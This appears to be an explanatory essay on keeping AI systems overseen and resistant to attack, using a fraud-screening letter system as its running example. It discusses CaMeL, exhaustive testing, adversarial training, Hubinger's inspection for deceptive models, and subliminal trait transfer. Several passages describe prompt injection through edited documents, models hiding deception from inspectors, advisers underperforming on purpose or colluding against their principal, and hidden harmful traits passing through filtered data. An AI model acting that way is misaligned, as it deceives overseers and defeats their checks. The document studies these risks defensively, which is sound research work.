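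Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the details are in the meeting notes. The planner writes a program that opens the notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, and sends the document. A fraudster who can edit the notes can't add a step to this program, but he can replace Bob's address with his own. CaMeL therefore labels every piece of data with its source and who may see it, and checks the labels before it sends anything.

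On AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with these protections, compared with 84 per cent for a system without them. The protection against added steps doesn't depend on the planner's training, so CaMeL comes closest of the three to what low-bandwidth oversight was meant to achieve. But the planner can't respond to what the documents contain. If a user asks it to do everything on a to-do list, it can't plan the work without seeing the list.

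CaMeL does not make the model that reads the documents any harder to manipulate. If the user asks whether a letter is fraudulent, and text in the letter tricks this model into answering "no", CaMeL returns the wrong answer without breaking any of its rules.

### Testing every input

If the set of possible inputs is small enough, developers can run the model on every one of them, which they can never do when the inputs are whole letters. The table assumes a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 1,000 calls a second.

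| Part of the letter tree | Possible inputs | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|
| Reader who sees ten words | 10⁴⁰ | About 3 × 10²⁹ years |
| Reader who sees two words | 10⁸ | 28 hours |
| Combiner who sees two answers of five words each | 10⁴⁰ | About 3 × 10²⁹ years |
| Combiner who sees two answers from a list of 10,000 | 10⁸ | 28 hours |

The combiners are therefore much easier to secure than the readers. Designers could write a list of 10,000 permitted answers, including "asks for a bank transfer" and "payment by Friday, or else", and have the software reject any other answer. If a phrase made every copy that read it repeat it, this check would also stop it from spreading up the tree, unless the phrase were on the list. Readers, however, have to process whatever the fraudster wrote. They could read two words at a time, but the tree would then need 1,279 calls, and hardly anyone can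 recognise a threat from two words.

Running the model takes a day, but judging its 10⁸ answers takes much longer. If people have already recorded the right answer to every input, developers can use that table instead of the copy. Testing saves work only if people don't have to check most of the answers. If an automatic rule clears 99.9 per cent of them, people could check the other 100,000 in about 278 hours at ten seconds each, but the result would be only as trustworthy as the rule.

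The test also relies on the model always giving the same answer to the same input. A model that samples its answers might give a harmful answer to a particular input once in a million calls, and testing that input once would usually miss it. Developers can avoid this problem by storing the tested answers and reusing them instead of calling the model again. Even a perfect score would apply only to single steps, and many correct steps can still add up to something harmful.

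### Training on attacks

When there are too many possible inputs to test, developers can fall back on adversarial training. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler describes an attempt to eliminate one kind of failure. His team used a language model that continued stories, and treated any continuation in which someone was injured as a stand-in for a catastrophe. They left that model unchanged and trained a separate classifier to reject injuries. The system then sampled continuations until the classifier accepted one. The team hoped that no input, even an adversarial one, would lead the classifier to accept an injury.

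*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) reports that training on attacks roughly doubled the time people needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that helped them and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. This is an improvement, but the classifier was still far from impossible to fool. Similarly, the Go programs learned to resist old attacks but lost to new ones.

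A classifier can recognise an injury by reading the story. For the letter system, the harmful output is "nothing unusual", which is also the right answer to most letters. A filter can't tell whether that answer is right without reading the letter, and then the fraudster can try to fool the filter as well.

A short reading limit reduces the human time this kind of training takes, because the worker can give the right answer to a ten-word attack within a minute.

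### Inspection by an amplified earlier model

Hubinger proposed a way to check the inside of a model as well as its answers. In an exchange with Wei Dai, he wrote the imitation loss as

L(M) = E over x drawn from X of ‖M(x) − Amp(M)(x)‖.

Amp(M)(x) is the answer a person gives to x with M's help, and the double bars stand for some measure of the distance between two answers. Training on this loss produces a series of models, M₁, M₂ and so on. A low loss only shows that a model gives the right answers to inputs from X, so Hubinger adds a second step. A person helped by an earlier model, Mᵢ, inspects the later models with tools meant to reveal how a network reaches its outputs.

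The inspector has to find a problem before a model becomes able to hide it. Let r be the smallest number of training steps in which an attack on the inspector could develop. Amp(Mᵢ) examines the models up to Mᵢ₊ᵣ₋₁ for the beginnings of an attack and, if it finds one, has developers retrain from just before the attack started. Dai was puzzled that a larger r, which ought to make the problem easier, would mean more models to inspect. Hubinger answered that a binary search could find the last model for which oversight still works. For 1,000 models this takes about ten inspections, as long as oversight doesn't start working again after it fails.

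Hubinger gave two reasons why the inspector might be hard to fool. First, it doesn't have to reach a confident verdict, because if it is unsure about a model, developers can retrain that model to be more transparent. Second, many attacks rely on information that the model has and the inspector lacks, but an amplified system should have all the information its model has.

In his 2020 overview, Hubinger is more careful about the second reason. If the model is inspected whenever its target changes, the inspector is at least as strong as any system the model learned to imitate. But the model may become stronger than those systems by finding a more compact way to do the same work, which it must do anyway for the method to be practical. Even a stronger inspector could miss a deception if hiding one is easier than finding one. Hubinger suggests looking for a property that is easier to check and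 would rule deception out. One candidate is myopia, which here means that the model chooses its output by how close it is to a fixed standard, such as what HCH would answer, and not by the output's effects.

The same overview describes a stricter version called relaxed adversarial training. Developers train the model both to match Amp(M) and to lower Amp(M)'s estimate of the probability of catastrophe, instead of inspecting the model from time to time. This puts steady pressure on the model to be safe, and also to look safe to Amp(M).

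Dai mostly questioned whether the inspection would catch enough. He asked how many calls to the earlier model it would take, what "look for any attacks" meant in practice, and how an inspector could catch every attack without raising so many false alarms that the method became impractical. Ruling out one class of attack helps little if others remain, so a strong argument would need a complete list of classes and a way to catch each one. Hubinger called this the hard part and "a very open question". He hoped that a better understanding of transparent models would make a complete list unnecessary, because the inspector could then accept only models whose workings it could verify.

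Hubinger and Dai also disagreed about the training process. Hubinger expected it to be much less clever than the model. He also expected it to be slow and continuous enough that some earlier model could always oversee the current one. Dai replied that a simple process with enough computing power can eventually find attacks that a clever one would miss, and that in the early rounds both the model and its overseer are simple too. For those rounds, Hubinger relied on the human having good enough tools to understand small models without a model's help.

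Dai also wasn't sure that training would stay gradual. People sometimes skip ahead when they can see where a line of work is going, and a future training method might do the same by adding pattern recognition to gradient descent. Such a jump could turn a harmless model deceptive between two inspections. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if future methods weren't smooth, but he gave no argument for that expectation.

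Dai became more optimistic when he learned that Hubinger wanted to train the model's answers by imitation and use the overseer's judgement only for the inspection. He had assumed that the model would also be rewarded for its answers, as he thought Christiano and Ought intended, which would let training exploit many more kinds of flaw. Hubinger shared his doubts about using reward for the answers. But imitation doesn't remove the danger entirely. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates a main system's ability to exploit its helpers as medium under ordinary imitation but high in the imitative version of iterated amplification.

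If this inspection worked, it would keep the model's aims under control while letting the model read whole letters and know more than any worker. It would give developers a different reason to trust the model without restoring the ten-word limit, but only if they had interpretability tools good enough to understand the model being inspected.

### Filtered-HCH

Hubinger told Dai that he would rather handle "weird hacky inputs" with something like filtered-HCH than with narrow reading. He didn't define filtered-HCH in that exchange, but judging by the name, it seems to mean an HCH tree in which a filter screens each message before a person reads it. Later work under Hubinger's mentorship used "the Filter" for a method of analysing the risks in a powerful AI system's outputs, which would screen outputs rather than inputs.

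On the first interpretation, people could read long passages and use their full judgement, as high-bandwidth overseers do, and the filter would have to remove dangerous passages. But something has to read a message to filter it. A person or model that reads the whole message is exposed to the attack the filter is supposed to stop. A group of narrow readers may miss threats that only show in longer passages.

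The filter would also have to be very accurate. If it stops 99.9 per cent of attacks and each attempt is independent, a fraudster who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Judging a letter takes 255 calls, so even a low rate of false alarms per call would interrupt the judging of many honest letters.

### When a model takes the human's place

Hubinger's overview notes that M can replace the human in Amp(M) for some fraction of the calls, more often when M is confident. Suppose people take 1 per cent of the calls. An average letter would then involve two or three people, and about 8 per cent of letters would involve none. If one call in a million would trigger a weakness that M has and people don't, a person would take such a call only once in every 100 million calls. Giving people the calls M is uncertain about helps if M is uncertain when it is wrong. But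 KataGo was usually confident until shortly before the ring attack succeeded.

The questions also change from round to round. People answer one set of questions, D, and a model learns to imitate them. In a later round, the model answers a different set, D*, in their place. The next model then trains to match these answers, which are predictions of what people would have said. Its loss can fall to zero even when both models are wrong about what people would say, because the loss no longer depends on human answers.

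Christiano faced this problem when discussing learning the prior, a later proposal of his. Another participant pointed out that an amplified human is partly a machine-learning model, so her answers on D* depend on how that model generalises. Christiano replied that developers definitely shouldn't train a model on D and then run it on D*, and don't need to, because they can train one model on both sets or run separate models. If the process starts again on D*, with unaided people supplying the first answers, the new targets again originate with humans. But this also brings back the human work that replacing the human was meant to save.

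Hubinger wrote that a model that seems to behave like a particular person, with no other guarantees, is clearly not safe to amplify and probably not even safe to train. Amplification would use many copies of the model to answer questions that the person was never asked.

Studies of image classifiers give mixed evidence about whether a model that learns from another also gains its resistance to attacks. According to *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, a small network can inherit much of a larger network's resistance even if it copies the larger one only on unaltered images. That is encouraging for a letter model that learns from ordinary letters, provided that its teacher was already resistant to attacks.

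*Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* describes a problem with also training the student on attacks. Researchers alter images so that the student misclassifies them, then use the teacher's answers as a guide to the right ones. As the student improves, the altered images get harder, and the teacher, which never trained on them, makes more mistakes. A human worker could correct the student on any attack that doesn't fool people, but an earlier model may give a wrong answer, which the student then learns as correct.

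### Traits that pass through unrelated data

When people write the training answers, an inspector can read them and form some idea of what the model will learn. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that inspection may not work when a model writes the answers. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. Software removed anything that wasn't a list of numbers in the required format. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the remaining lists. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before training and about 60 per cent afterwards.

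A more worrying trait passed on in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher on insecure computer code, which led it to give harmful advice. They then removed numbers with well-known bad associations, such as 666, from the lists it wrote. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of a set of ordinary questions, compared with under 1 per cent for students trained on a normal teacher's numbers.

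Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters, and let v be the small change that turned the starting model into the teacher. Let J(x) describe how the model's outputs on input x respond to small changes in its parameters. If the student takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, under a squared-error loss, its parameters move in the direction

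u = E over x of [ J(x)ᵀ J(x) v ].

The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is then

u · v = E over x of ‖J(x) v‖²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the student's step never points away from the change that made the teacher different.

This is a weak guarantee, because a step at right angles to v would also satisfy it. It covers only one small step and assumes that the student trains on the teacher's full, unfiltered outputs. The students in the experiments trained on samples of text instead. A member of the team agreed in an online discussion that no one would have predicted the experimental results from the theorem alone.

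The effect also depends on a shared starting point, and the traits usually didn't pass between a teacher and student that came from different base models. A person shares no parameters with a language model, so her hidden traits can't reach her imitator this way. Hidden traits could pass this way once a model replaces her as the teacher, because developers will probably train each new model from the same base as the last, or from the last model itself. If M₃ acquires a hidden fault, a reviewer could read every answer it wrote for M₄, find nothing wrong, and still let the fault through.

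Starting each round from a different base model might block this route. The new model could have weaknesses of its own, but it would be less likely to inherit old ones that nobody can see. Changing the base model would not stop visible faults from spreading, because even unrelated models can pick these up by copying answers.

### A 2025 proposal and its critics

In 2025, Cole Wyeth, with help from Abram Demski, proposed a different way to repeat imitation, called Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation. In each round, a trusted principal, at first a person, takes advice from a slightly more intelligent AI, following a strict protocol for deciding which advice is safe to use. A new model then learns to imitate the principal and adviser together and becomes the principal in the next round. The extra ability comes from the adviser, which developers can train by any method, rather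 than from many copies working together, as in iterated amplification.

One of his examples shows how limits on the adviser help the principal. The principal can take $6 or accept a bet that picks one of ten puzzles at random and pays $10 if its solution has a certain property, which half of all solutions have. The principal can't solve the puzzles, but can check a solution. If the adviser shows that seven of them pay, the bet is worth at least $7, and the principal should accept it. If the adviser shows this for only five, it may be hiding the fact that the others don't pay, in which case the bet is worth $5. But if the principal knows that the other five are too hard even for the adviser, then the adviser can't have selected which of those to reveal, so they are as likely to pay as not, and the bet is worth $7.50.

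Wyeth would start with very narrow communication. The principal chooses a mathematical statement, and the adviser tries to prove or disprove it. A program checks the proof and the principal never reads it, so the adviser's only choice is whether to fail on purpose, which conveys one bit. Limiting what the adviser can send is the counterpart of limiting what the overseer reads. But 27 such replies together carry as much information as a choice among 10⁸ messages. A commenter noted that an adviser would have far more room for manipulation if it could choose what to prove.

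For the distillation step, Wyeth relied on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably safe. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that imitation captures a person at one moment but not how that person learns over weeks and months, so each distillation would lose a great deal of ability. Developers could add a separate method for learning on the job, but the result would no longer be a pure imitator, and Cohen and Hutter's argument wouldn't cover it. His example was a Pac-Man player that imitates people who are kind to the ghosts but will soon stop being kind if it keeps learning from its score.

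Wyeth answered that a good enough imitation of someone who learns would also learn, and in the same way. Byrnes doubted that this could work in practice. He asked whether a model trained on every stage of a chess program's improvement up to grandmaster level could, without further training, keep improving until it was far stronger than any human. Wyeth thought that today's methods certainly couldn't do this but that future imitators might, if they could play about as many games as the original program had.

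If Byrnes is right, a model trained to imitate a worker who has handled letters for one month may stay at that level while she gets better at spotting fraud. Developers would have to collect new answers from her to remove that limit.

Another commenter asked where the data for the first distillation would come from. Only the principal can produce it, so it would cover few of the situations that the copy might face later. Wyeth expected developers to solve this generalisation problem before any system became dangerous. A third concern was that successive advisers might share a harmful goal and work together against the principal. Wyeth thought this very unlikely because they would come from separate training runs. Given Cloud and colleagues' findings, separate runs may not be enough if the advisers share a base model and learn from each other's outputs.

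Wyeth put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25 per cent even if developers did everything right. He later said he doubted the plan was workable, because it is very hard to limit how much computation a language model can use on a problem. The model may have done a huge amount of the relevant work during training. In the bet example, the principal could then never be sure that any puzzle was too hard for the adviser.

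His follow-up, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, drops much of this machinery and aims for a faithful imitation of one person. It doesn't assume that ordinary training will provide one, because Wyeth suspects that imitation with very large neural networks isn't safe by default. Dai doubted that a copy would stay faithful outside its training data. He called this a notorious problem and said he had heard of little progress on it. Wyeth thought methods were improving quickly and researchers were coming to understand them better.

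In a later note, Wyeth wrote that he considered the biggest obstacle to be giving the model, as input, everything in the outside world that affects what the person does. Without that input, the model has to model the rest of the world as well as the person. He expected this to require a very carefully constructed environment and didn't know how difficult it would be to build one. For a worker who judges ten words at a time, developers would have to keep her from reading the morning's newspaper or include it in the model's input.
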